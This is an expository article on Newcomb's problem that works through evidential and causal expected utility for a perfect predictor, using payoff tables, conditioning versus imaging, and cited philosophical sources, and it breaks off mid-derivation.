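# Evidential decision theory and the perfect predictor: why outcomes that defy the prediction get probability zero

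## Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it predicted two-boxing, it left the opaque box empty. The person knows all of this except the prediction.

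Evidential and causal decision theory give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the chooser performs the act. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so it rates higher. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about. The contents of the box are already settled, so two-boxing rates higher by $1,000. If the chooser is certain that the prediction is correct, the evidential calculation gives probability zero to taking both boxes and finding the million, while the causal calculation still counts that outcome.

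The possible payoffs fit in a table of four cells. "Full" and "empty" describe the opaque box.

| | Full (one-boxing predicted) | Empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The choice and the prediction differ in two of the cells, the mismatch outcomes: one-boxing with an empty box, which pays nothing, and two-boxing with a full box, which pays the most. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in either column, which decision theorists call dominance.

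### Where the problem came from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from David Kruskal, a Princeton scientist and a friend of both men, at what Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in his 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which set off decades of argument. Martin Gardner introduced the puzzle to a much larger audience in his July 1973 *Scientific American* column. Readers sent more than 650 pages of letters, which Gardner gave to Nozick. Nozick's reply fills most of Gardner's March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

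Nozick's predictor in that column is a "Being", perhaps a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains, or perhaps God. To deter random choices, Nozick stipulates that the Being leaves the second box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. He says only that the Being is "almost certainly" right. A perfect predictor, one the chooser is certain has predicted correctly, is a special case of the puzzle and not the version that made it famous.

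### Acts, states and credences

Both calculations use the same terms. An act is something the chooser can do, here one-boxing or two-boxing. A state is a way the rest of the world might be, here full or empty, and states must be defined so that exactly one holds. An act and a state together fix an outcome, such as going home with $1,001,000. The utility of an outcome, written u(A,S) for act A and state S, is a number representing how much the chooser wants it. Discussions of Newcomb's problem usually let utility equal dollars. This is a simplification, since a second million may well matter less to a person than the first, but it is harmless here.

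A credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.5 that the box is full means the chooser thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Credences, written P, obey the rules of probability, so the credences that the box is full and that it is empty must add up to 1.

The last piece is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Probability theory defines it as a ratio:

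P(S|A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Her credence that she will study is 0.5, and her credence that she will both study and pass is 0.45. Her probability of passing given that she studies is then 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. This ratio is defined only when P(A) is above zero, which causes a problem later.

The same student's choice shows why the conditional probabilities matter. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives her these utilities: 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study, and −2 for failing without study. She notices that whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied, so she decides not to study. This is a mistake, because studying makes her more likely to pass. If her probability of passing is 0.9 when she studies and 0.2 when she does not, the expected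 utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

### The evidential formula

What the student has just computed is an evidential expected utility. In general:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × u(A,S)

The sign Σ means that the multiplication is done for each state and the results are added up. The formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Looking back on it in *Decision*, Jeffrey describes an act as a proposition that the chooser can make true, and its "desirability" as the utility the chooser expects conditional on that proposition. Propositions other than acts can also be desirable in this sense, so a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one without any power over the weather. V measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true, so philosophers often call it news value.

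Now apply it to the boxes. Suppose the chooser is 99 percent confident that the prediction is correct, whichever choice it concerns. Then P(full|one-box) = 0.99 and P(full|two-box) = 0.01, and the sums are:

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990 = 11,000

One-boxing wins by 979,000. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that the two acts tie when the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, only a little better than a coin toss, and that one-boxing wins at any higher accuracy.

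In the calculation above, "99 percent accurate" means that the prediction is correct for 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers. That leaves open how likely the chooser is to one-box. Suppose someone adds that, of those for whom the box is full, 99 percent one-box. This is an extra assumption, though it sounds like the same claim. By Jeffrey's formula for the odds that such figures imply, it makes one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely. The description of the problem would then fix, before any deliberation, the chooser's credence about what he or she will do. For this reason, Jeffrey came to suspect that Newcomb problems are "ill posed as decision problems." The suspicion applies only to versions that specify both the probability of the prediction given the choice and the probability of the choice given the prediction, and the 99 percent case above specifies only the former.

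### The causal formula

Nozick's worry about conditional probabilities came from a different kind of case, which he retells in the 1974 column. A man knows that one of two people, S or T, is his father. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and T did not carry the gene. The gene also inclines people towards scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he has the disease. But choosing it would be evidence that S is his father, so he reasons that he had better play baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career cannot change who his father is.

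If the future scholar should ignore the fact that his choice is bad news, perhaps the person in front of the boxes should do the same. Nozick thought so, but he was careful about how much an analogy can prove. He held that anyone who uses a clear case to settle an unclear one must explain why the second is unclear, and that the explanation must not be a reason for treating the two cases differently. He asked the same of the one-boxers who wrote in to say that the problem is no different from one in which the chooser moves first and openly.

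Robert Stalnaker supplied the missing formula in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in May 1972. He proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of a counterfactual, which is a statement of what would happen if something were done, whether or not it is done. The chooser would then ask how likely it is that the opaque box would be full if they took both boxes, instead of how likely it is that the box is full given that they take both. Stalnaker wrote that an act can be good evidence for a state it does nothing to produce, and that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act. Gibbard and Harper (1976) developed the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they introduced the letters V for the evidential quantity and U for the causal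 one.

Stalnaker's version assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome would result from each act, but this assumption can fail. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin that has not yet landed. Someone offers a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if I took the bet I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets credence zero, so the terrible bet has an expected utility of zero and the formula permits taking it.

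David Lewis's formula, from 1981, avoids this difficulty. In a simple form it reads:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A,K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend on the present act. Where the outcome of an act is a matter of chance, K can specify the chances. Where each act has one definite result, K is a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, and Gallow proves that Lewis's formula then gives the same numbers as the one from Stalnaker and from Gibbard and Harper. Newcomb's problem is of this second kind, because each choice has exactly one payoff once the contents of the box are fixed.

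Four hypotheses about the opaque box are conceivable. It might be full whatever the chooser does, or empty whatever the chooser does. It might be full if the chooser one-boxes and empty otherwise, or the other way round. The last two would require the choice to affect a prediction that the predictor has already made. A chooser who is sure that causes do not run backwards in time gives them no credence, and the list shrinks to two: full regardless and empty regardless. If p is the chooser's credence that the box is full, then:

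U(one-box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(two-box) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by 1,000 for any value of p. The predictor's 99 percent accuracy affects the calculation only through p. If a chooser thinks one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely, p = 0.5, so one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If the chooser is 90 percent confident of one-boxing, p = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and the values are 892,000 and 893,000. Both values rise together because the same p is used for both acts. The evidential calculation instead uses a credence in a full box of 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, and this difference accounts for the whole disagreement between the two calculations.

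Causal decision theorists do not expect to leave with the million. Stalnaker says in his letter that someone who has rationally taken both boxes should then bet on having failed to get it. Had that person taken one box, the sensible bet would have been on having got it. He sees no cause for regret, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not what was in the box. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 article, accuses the noncausal theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Evidential decision theorists can accept the description of V as news value and deny that acting on it is irrational. Someone who wants money seems to have an excellent reason to make the choice after which they expect to have far more of it.

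### How opinion divides

Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over which answer was right. Each half thought the other was "just being silly", he wrote in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. Of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist.

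Professional philosophers lean the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, reported in Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 39.0 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2 percent towards one, with the rest undecided or giving other answers. Among decision theorists, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one, according to the online breakdown *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. That group had only 48 members, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but a margin of more than three to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

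All of these figures are for a predictor that might be wrong, or at least one whose description does not rule out error. That possibility accounts for most of the value V assigns to two-boxing. The outcome in which the chooser takes both boxes and finds the million contributes 10,010 of the 11,000 at 99 percent accuracy, and 50,050 of the 51,000 at 95 percent. The causal calculation also includes this outcome, but weights it by p, the chooser's overall credence that the money is there. What happens to the two calculations, and to the case for each, when the accuracy is 100 percent?

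## The evidential calculation when the prediction is certain to be right

When the prediction is certain to be right, both outcomes in which the act differs from the prediction get probability zero. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 by the evidential calculation, and two-boxing is worth $1,000. The derivation needs only the ratio definition of conditional probability and the assumption that the chooser is certain the prediction is correct but not yet certain which act they will choose.

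### The joint table

Let q be the chooser's credence that they will one-box, where q is strictly between 0 and 1. Their credence that they will two-box is then 1 − q. The prediction is correct in two of the four outcomes: one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. If the chooser is certain that the prediction is correct, these two outcomes have a combined probability of 1. The other two therefore have a combined probability of 0, and since probabilities can't be negative, each has probability 0.

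The probabilities of the two ways of one-boxing must add up to q. Since one-boxing with an empty box has probability 0, one-boxing with a full box has probability q. In the same way, two-boxing with an empty box has probability 1 − q.

| | Full | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | q | 0 | q |
| Two-box | 0 | 1 − q | 1 − q |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The bottom row shows that the chooser's credence in a full box equals their credence in one-boxing. Someone who is 60 percent confident of one-boxing is also 60 percent confident that the million is there.

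In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes a simpler choice with the same pattern, which he calls No Difference. The chooser takes one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which have identical contents. Each holds $100 if the prediction was Lefty and $10 if it was Righty. The chooser is certain that the prediction is accurate, so their credence that they will take Lefty and get $100 equals their credence that they will take Lefty.

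### Conditioning on each act

To condition on an act, divide each entry in its row by the row's total:

P(full|one-box) = q / q = 1

P(empty|one-box) = 0 / q = 0

P(full|two-box) = 0 / (1 − q) = 0

P(empty|two-box) = (1 − q) / (1 − q) = 1

Now put these into the formula for V:

V(one-box) = 1 × 1,000,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000

V(two-box) = 0 × 1,001,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

The answer does not contain q, because q cancels in the divisions. If q = 0.6, the probability of a full box is 0.6/0.6 = 1 given one-boxing and 0/0.4 = 0 given two-boxing. If q = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.01/0.01 = 1 and 0/0.99 = 0. In the second case the chooser is 99 percent confident that the opaque box is empty, but one-boxing still has a value of 1,000,000, because V(one-box) is an average over only the cases in which the chooser one-boxes, and the box contains the million in all of them.

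The divisions require q to be strictly between 0 and 1. Joyce (1999) points out in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that if the chooser is already certain of performing one act, Jeffrey's formula leaves the value of the other undefined.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, impose a stricter condition. They require the predictor's error rate ε to be above zero, which excludes the perfect predictor, so that the agent can condition on any act it might consider. They start with an even chance that the box is full and a small ε, and Bayes' rule then gives P(full|one-box) = 1 − ε and P(full|two-box) = ε. The value of one-boxing is (1 − ε) × 1,000,000, and the value of two-boxing is 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000.

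This condition is unnecessary for a single choice. With ε = 0, their formulas give 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing without dividing by zero, because each act still has an overall probability of 0.5. The condition matters if the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. With an error rate of 1 percent, an agent that looks and then takes both boxes expects 501,000, while one that one-boxes without looking expects 990,000. With no error, an agent that looked and saw the million could not condition on two-boxing, since two-boxing would then have probability zero.

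### Describing the states differently

The same values come out if the states are "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect". *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* recommends this pair for evidential decision theory. The payoffs are the same four amounts in a new arrangement:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

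The chooser's credence that the prediction is correct is 1 whichever act they condition on, so the first column gives both values of V. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better by $1,001,000 if the prediction is incorrect but worse by $999,000 if it is correct.

The exam example showed that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts, or dominance reasoning leads the student astray. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the two theories disagree because they require different kinds of independence. Evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence, which means that conditioning on an act leaves the probability of each state unchanged. Whether the prediction is correct or incorrect meets this requirement, but whether the box is full or empty does not, since the probability of a full box is q overall but 1 given one-boxing.

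Causal decision theory requires instead that the act have no causal influence on the state, which reverses the results. The choice influences whether the prediction is correct, but not what is in the box. If the predictor has forecast one-boxing, the chooser makes the forecast correct by one-boxing. A causal decision theorist therefore rejects the new table and returns to the states "full" and "empty", where two-boxing dominates.

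### From overall accuracy to accuracy for each choice

So far we have assumed that the chooser is certain, overall, that the prediction is correct. A chooser who is certain of this cannot also suspect that the predictor is worse at recognising two-boxers. This already follows from the table, but a direct proof shows why.

Let a be the probability that the prediction is correct given one-boxing, and b the probability that it is correct given two-boxing. The overall probability of an error is:

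q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)

If the prediction is certain to be right, this sum is 0. Neither of its two terms can be negative, so both are 0. Since q and 1 − q are both positive, 1 − a and 1 − b must be 0, which means a = b = 1.

Overall accuracy below 100 percent guarantees much less than perfect accuracy does. Suppose a predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone, and a chooser is 99 percent likely to one-box. The predictor is 99 percent accurate overall but wrong whenever the chooser two-boxes. The box is full either way, so V(two-box) = 1,001,000 and an evidential chooser should take both boxes.

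When the prediction is certain to be right, we can also state its accuracy in both directions, from choice to prediction and from prediction to choice, without fixing how likely the chooser is to one-box, which was Jeffrey's worry. P(full|one-box) and P(one-box|full) both equal q/q = 1 for every permitted value of q, so they don't determine the chooser's credence about their own choice.

### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

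A chooser who is certain that the prediction is right assigns probability zero to taking both boxes and finding the million. This zero applies to the combination, but it is easy to misread as applying to the box's contents alone or the act alone.

| Probability | For any q | If q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing with a full box, P(two-box and full) | 0 | 0 |
| A full box given two-boxing, P(full\|two-box) | 0 | 0 |
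| A full box, P(full) | q | 0.6 |
| Two-boxing, P(two-box) | 1 − q | 0.4 |

Suppose a tourist has lost track of the days of the week and is certain that the museum is closed on Mondays. Her credence is 1/7 that today is Monday, 6/7 that the museum is open, and 0 that both are true. She would be wrong to conclude that today cannot be Monday, or that the museum must be closed. Similarly, a chooser with q = 0.6 thinks that the box is probably full and that two-boxing is quite likely. The probability of two-boxing with a full box would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if the chooser thought the prediction had nothing to do with the choice, but it is 0 because the chooser is certain that the prediction is right.

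The first two rows of the table are both zero, but they are different quantities. The joint probability is the probability that the chooser two-boxes and the box contains the million, so it depends on how likely the chooser is to two-box. The conditional probability is the probability of the million given that the chooser two-boxes. With the predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody, the joint probability is only 0.01, because two-boxing is unlikely, while the conditional probability is 1. V uses the conditional probability, so an outcome does not lose weight merely because the chooser is unlikely to perform the act.

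### Probability zero and impossibility

The zero probability of two-boxing with a full box comes entirely from the chooser's beliefs about the predictor, not from an extra rule in evidential decision theory. The formula for V(two-box) still includes that outcome's payoff of $1,001,000, but multiplies it by zero, so the size of the payoff makes no difference. At 99 percent accuracy, the formula multiplied it by 0.01.

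Causal decision theorists can also accept a conditional probability of zero for outcomes that defy the prediction. Stalnaker, who recommends two-boxing, holds that conditioning is the right way to revise one's beliefs. He objects only to using the result to evaluate an act.

Probability zero also does not mean that the outcome is logically impossible. The predictor could expect one-boxing and fill the box, and the chooser could then take both boxes and go home with $1,001,000, without any contradiction. It would be a contradiction for the chooser to take only the opaque box and also take both boxes on the same occasion. The rules of probability require contradictions to have probability zero, but they allow other outcomes to have it too. Likewise, the museum might open on a Monday for a public holiday, and the tourist would then have been certain of something false.

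Gallow treats No Difference in this way. He lists four "relevant possibilities", including taking Righty when the boxes hold $100 and taking Lefty when they hold $10. The chooser gives each of these two zero credence, but Gallow keeps both in his model and specifies what either act would bring about in each.

Credence zero is still an extreme attitude. Someone who has taken both boxes and is certain that the opaque one is empty should be willing to stake their house on it to win a cent. Conditioning on later evidence could also never raise a credence of zero. Most people trust nothing that much, and only a very unusual predictor would justify that much trust.

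Some versions of the problem make the stronger assumption that the predictor cannot make a mistake, perhaps because it is a God who by nature knows everything. The predictor's nature then makes the mismatch outcomes impossible. A chooser who is certain of that description also gives them probability zero, so V has the same values as before. The evidential calculation therefore cannot establish that two-boxing with a full box is impossible, and that conclusion requires a further premise about the predictor.

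### Why one-boxing is the better news

The perfect predictor makes news value easy to see. Suppose the chooser forgets their choice before opening anything, then finds a note that reads "You took one box." They now know that they have a million dollars. If the note had read "You took both", they would know that they had $1,000.

How much the note improves the chooser's prospects depends on what they expected before reading it. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, describes Jeffrey's rule for this: the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Before reading the note, the chooser knows only that they did one thing or the other, and expects:

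q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

If the agent's probability of one-boxing is q = 0.6, their expected payoff is 600,400. Learning that they one-boxed raises it by 399,600, and learning that they two-boxed lowers it by 599,400. With q = 0.01, the expected payoff starts at 10,990, and the same two discoveries raise it by 989,010 or lower it by 9,990. In both cases, the expected payoff given one-boxing is 999,000 higher than the expected payoff given two-boxing. So q affects how surprising each act would be, but not how the acts compare.

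That difference has two parts. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, distinguishes what an act would cause from what it only indicates about the world. One-boxing causes the chooser to lose the $1,000 in the transparent box. It also indicates that the predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, while two-boxing indicates that it has not. V adds the two parts to get 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000. Jeffrey saw nothing wrong with this because he held, in a line Gallow quotes from *The Logic of Decision*, that preferring something as news is the same as preferring it as an act, "for you make the news".

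Gallow disagrees, and uses No Difference to object. The news value of Lefty is 100 and that of Righty is 10, so an evidential chooser would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty, even though the two boxes have the same contents. Suppose a friend can see inside both boxes. Whether she sees $100 in each or $10 in each, she will think the payment is wasted, because Righty contains the same amount as Lefty. Gallow thinks the chooser can control what it is rational for them to believe about the money, and mistakes this for control over the money itself.

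An evidential decision theorist can reply that the friend's credences do not settle the matter. If the friend is as certain of the prediction as the chooser is, then on seeing $100 in each box she is certain that the chooser will take Lefty, so she too gives probability zero to the chooser taking Righty and getting $100. When she calls the payment a waste, she is relying on what the chooser would have got by taking Righty, which she is certain will not happen.

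## The causal calculation and the outcomes it still counts

The causal calculation starts from the same credences. The chooser's credence in a full box is q, the same as their credence in one-boxing, and the causal formula uses that single figure for both acts:

U(one-box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

U(two-box) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is still ahead by 1,000, so making the predictor perfect does nothing to narrow the margin.

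If q = 0.6, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $601,000. Of the $601,000, $600,600 comes from taking both boxes and finding the million, an outcome the chooser is certain will not occur. The other outcome that defies the prediction, one-boxing and finding the box empty, has a weight of 0.4 in U(one-box) but adds nothing to the total because it pays $0.

U(two-box) therefore does not measure what a two-boxer will take home. It is 11,000 when q = 0.01 and 991,000 when q = 0.99, yet in both cases the chooser is certain that two-boxers leave with $1,000.

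### Imaging on an act

The weight of 0.6 comes from imaging, a way of supposing an act that differs from conditioning on it. Imaging treats each of the four outcomes as a possible world and moves each world's probability to the world that would result if the chooser performed the act there.

Suppose the act is two-boxing. In the world where the chooser one-boxes and the box is full, the box would still be full if the chooser took both boxes, so this world's probability, q, moves to the world where the chooser two-boxes and the box is full. The world where the chooser two-boxes and the box is empty keeps its probability of 1 − q, because the chooser already two-boxes there. The other two worlds have no probability to move.

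| | One-box, full | One-box, empty | Two-box, full | Two-box, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original credences | q | 0 | 0 | 1 − q |
| Conditioned on two-boxing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Imaged on two-boxing | 0 | 0 | q | 1 − q |
| Conditioned on one-boxing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaged on one-boxing | q | 1 − q | 0 | 0 |

V for an act is the sum of the four payoffs, each multiplied by its probability in the act's conditioned row. U is the same sum with the probabilities from the imaged row.

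In general, the probability of a world w after imaging on an act A is:

P^A(w) = Σ P(v) × v^A(w)

The sum runs over every world v, and v^A(w) is the probability that w would result if the chooser did A in v. In Newcomb's problem this probability is always 0 or 1, but it can be in between if the act sets off a chance process. Gallow explains that Howard Sobel and James Joyce both based their versions of causal decision theory on this formula.

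Conditioning and imaging correspond to two ways of supposing something in ordinary speech. A cook who trusts her smoke alarm completely can say, "If the alarm is silent, nothing is burning." Conditioning is like that inference. Imaging is like asking what would happen if she took the battery out while the toast was burning. The alarm would be silent, but the toast would still burn.

Some causal decision theorists use imaging to evaluate acts, but Lewis's theory conditions on the act within each dependency hypothesis. Listwa (2018) objects in *The faulty signal problem* that Lewis therefore still sees the chooser as someone who makes evidence, as evidential theorists do, and that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging. In Newcomb's problem, both methods give the same numbers.

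### What happens to a zero

If an outcome X has probability zero, it still has probability zero conditional on any act A with positive probability. X and A together cannot be more probable than X alone, so P(X and A) = 0. Therefore P(X|A) = P(X and A) / P(A) = 0.

Unlike conditioning, imaging can raise a probability of zero. A world's probability after imaging is the total it receives from all the worlds, so a world that started at zero can gain probability from one that had some. For example, two-boxing with a full box starts at zero and receives q from one-boxing with a full box.

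A chooser who conditions on two-boxing stays certain that the prediction is correct, but their credence in a full box drops from q to 0. If they image on two-boxing instead, their credence in a full box stays at q, but their credence that the prediction is correct drops from 1 to 1 − q. They cannot keep both the certainty and the credence of q, because two-boxing and a correct prediction together imply that the box is empty.

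Causal decision theorists keep the credence about the box fixed. Gallow states this as a rule, Causal Independence: if something is causally independent of the choice, supposing a different choice does not change it. He motivates the rule with an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems plainly true that you would have won by betting, even though the chance of winning was one half when you declined.

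The rule also preserves some certainties. In a case Gallow calls Foreknown Loss, a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but an oracle who knows the future has announced tails. Someone who used the coin's 50 percent chance would value the bet at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25 and accept it, knowing it will lose. Gallow calls this terrible advice. His rule keeps the probability of heads at zero because betting has no influence on how the coin lands, so the bet is worth −50. When causal choosers suppose an act, they keep the certainty of tails because it doesn't depend on whether they bet. In Newcomb's problem, they drop the certainty that the prediction matches the choice, because a different choice would break the match.

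A theory can restore the zero probabilities by imaging first and conditioning afterwards. Christopher Hitchcock proposed such a theory, and Gallow tests it on a case called Sticker. A child and her sister each have a gift under the Christmas tree. One gift holds a toy and the other a lump of coal. The child must put a purely decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and the oracle announces that the gift with the sticker will turn out to hold the toy.

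There are four combinations of toy and sticker, and before the announcement each has probability 1/4. The usual causal method first conditions on the announcement, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that the child has both the toy and the sticker and 1/2 that her sister has both. Imaging on the child stickering her own gift then moves the sister's half to a combination the oracle has ruled out, in which the child's gift has the sticker but holds coal. The child's probability of getting the toy is 1/2 wherever she puts the sticker.

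Hitchcock reverses the order, imaging on the act first and then conditioning on the announcement, which removes the combinations that conflict with it. The child is then certain to get the toy if she puts the sticker on her own gift, and her sister is certain to get it otherwise, so she should put the sticker on her own gift. Gallow objects that the sticker doesn't change what Santa has already put in the boxes. He also notes that Hitchcock's theory differs from the usual one only over news from the future. In a case like No Difference, where the certainty comes from an earlier prediction, the two theories agree.

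### The same calculation on a causal graph

Statisticians draw causal relations as a graph in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Sjölander (2026) draws such a graph for Newcomb's problem in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, with an equation for each variable. Arrows run from the person's background and way of making decisions to both the prediction and the act. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first.

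To find out what would happen if people two-boxed, Sjölander deletes the equation that normally determines the act and sets the act to two-boxing. Everything that does not lie downstream of the act stays as it was, including the prediction. If x is the small sum and z the large one, the average payoffs are:

Everyone one-boxes: z × P(full)

Everyone two-boxes: x + z × P(full)

These are U(one-box) and U(two-box) in different notation. Sjölander describes the predictor only as highly accurate, but this comparison doesn't depend on its accuracy, so the same result holds for a perfect predictor.

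The graph suggests a way to picture the weight q. Imagine 1,000 people facing a perfect predictor, where 600 one-box and get the million, while 400 two-box and find the opaque box empty. Conditioning on two-boxing means looking only at the 400, who have $1,000 each. Intervening means imagining that all 1,000 take both boxes, with the contents left as they are. The 400 would still get $1,000, but the other 600 would get $1,001,000, for an average of $601,000 across all 1,000 people. This average counts an outcome, $1,001,000, that nobody in the actual population has.

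Sjölander also considers a policy-maker who intervenes further up the graph by changing the decision theory that people follow, for example through education. This might change the predictions as well as the acts, since a predictor could pick up signs of how someone reasons. If a person's decision theory completely determines the prediction, evidential choosers get $1,000,000 each and causal choosers get $1,000. If it has no effect on the prediction, causal choosers get $1,000 more than evidential choosers. Causal decision theorists can accept both results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can recommend cultivating a disposition to one-box before the prediction, while still holding that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place.

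### Changing a payoff that the chooser never expects to receive

So far the extra weight has changed the comparison by only $1,000. Its effect is easier to see if we change the payoff of the outcome that receives it. Suppose a penalty lowers the payoff for taking both boxes when the opaque one is full to −$5,000,000. Everything else stays the same, and q = 0.6.

V(one-box) = 1 × 1,000,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000

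V(two-box) = 0 × (−5,000,000) + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

U(one-box) = 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600,000

U(two-box) = 0.6 × (−5,000,000) + 0.4 × 1,000 = −2,999,600

The evidential values are unchanged, but the causal value of two-boxing has fallen by more than 3.6 million, so the causal advice has changed from two-boxing to one-boxing. If the cell paid five billion instead, U(two-box) would rise sharply and V(two-box) would still be 1,000.

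An evidential decision theorist will find this strange, because the chooser is certain that nobody will ever pay the penalty, so its size should not affect the choice. A causal decision theorist will say that the chooser is 60 percent confident that the opaque box is full. If it is, also taking the second box would turn a gain of $1,000,000 into a loss of $5,000,000, which is an excellent reason to leave the second box alone.

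With the penalty in place, two-boxing has the higher causal value only if q is below 1/6,001. Someone that sure they will two-box is equally sure that the opaque box is empty, and so has almost nothing to fear from the penalty. The causal advice can therefore depend on what the chooser already expects to do, which it never did with the original payoffs.

### What the weight measures

Causal decision theorists put weight q on $1,001,000 without predicting that anyone will get it. Gallow writes the calculation in a way that makes this clear. The calculation uses the chooser's credences, what the act would bring about in each world, and how much the chooser wants each result. Imaging first combines the credences with what the act would bring about. We can instead first combine what the act would bring about with how much the chooser wants it, then bring in the credences at the end, and get the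 same total.

Done this second way, the calculation uses no outcomes with probability zero. Two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000 in the world where the chooser one-boxes with a full box, and it pays $1,000 in the world where they two-box with an empty box. U(two-box) is the average of these two amounts, weighted by the chooser's original credences, q and 1 − q. Here q is the chooser's credence in an ordinary outcome, one-boxing and getting the million, and $1,001,000 is what they could have had in that outcome.

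Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, define the actual value of an act as the value of the outcome that would result if the chooser performed it, whether or not they do. U is the chooser's expectation of an act's actual value, given what they believe now. V is their expectation of the same quantity conditional on performing the act. With a perfect predictor, two-boxing has an actual value of 1,001,000 with probability q and of 1,000 with probability 1 − q. Conditional on two-boxing, its actual value is certain to be 1,000. So both theories can be read as estimating the same quantity, but they differ on whether the chooser should treat the act itself as evidence about that quantity.

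On the causal view, outcomes that defy the prediction should not get probability zero. Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals keep the prediction fixed when the choice varies. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that the English "would" always works this way, but accepts that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate that theirs does.

Perhaps a causal decision theorist could keep the counterfactuals but drop the weight on the excluded outcome. Andy Egan, a critic of the theory, argued that people should weight each counterfactual by the credence they will have in it once they have acted. His example is Mary, who is thinking of shooting a dictator. She fears that a brain lesion causes both murderous impulses and bad aim. She now thinks she would hit him if she shot, because she probably won't shoot and probably doesn't have the lesion. But if she does shoot, she will have reason to think she has the lesion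 and will miss. Egan concludes that she should not shoot.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows where this leads. If the chooser performs act A, then "if I did A, S would hold" is true exactly when S is true. Write A > S for that counterfactual. Then:

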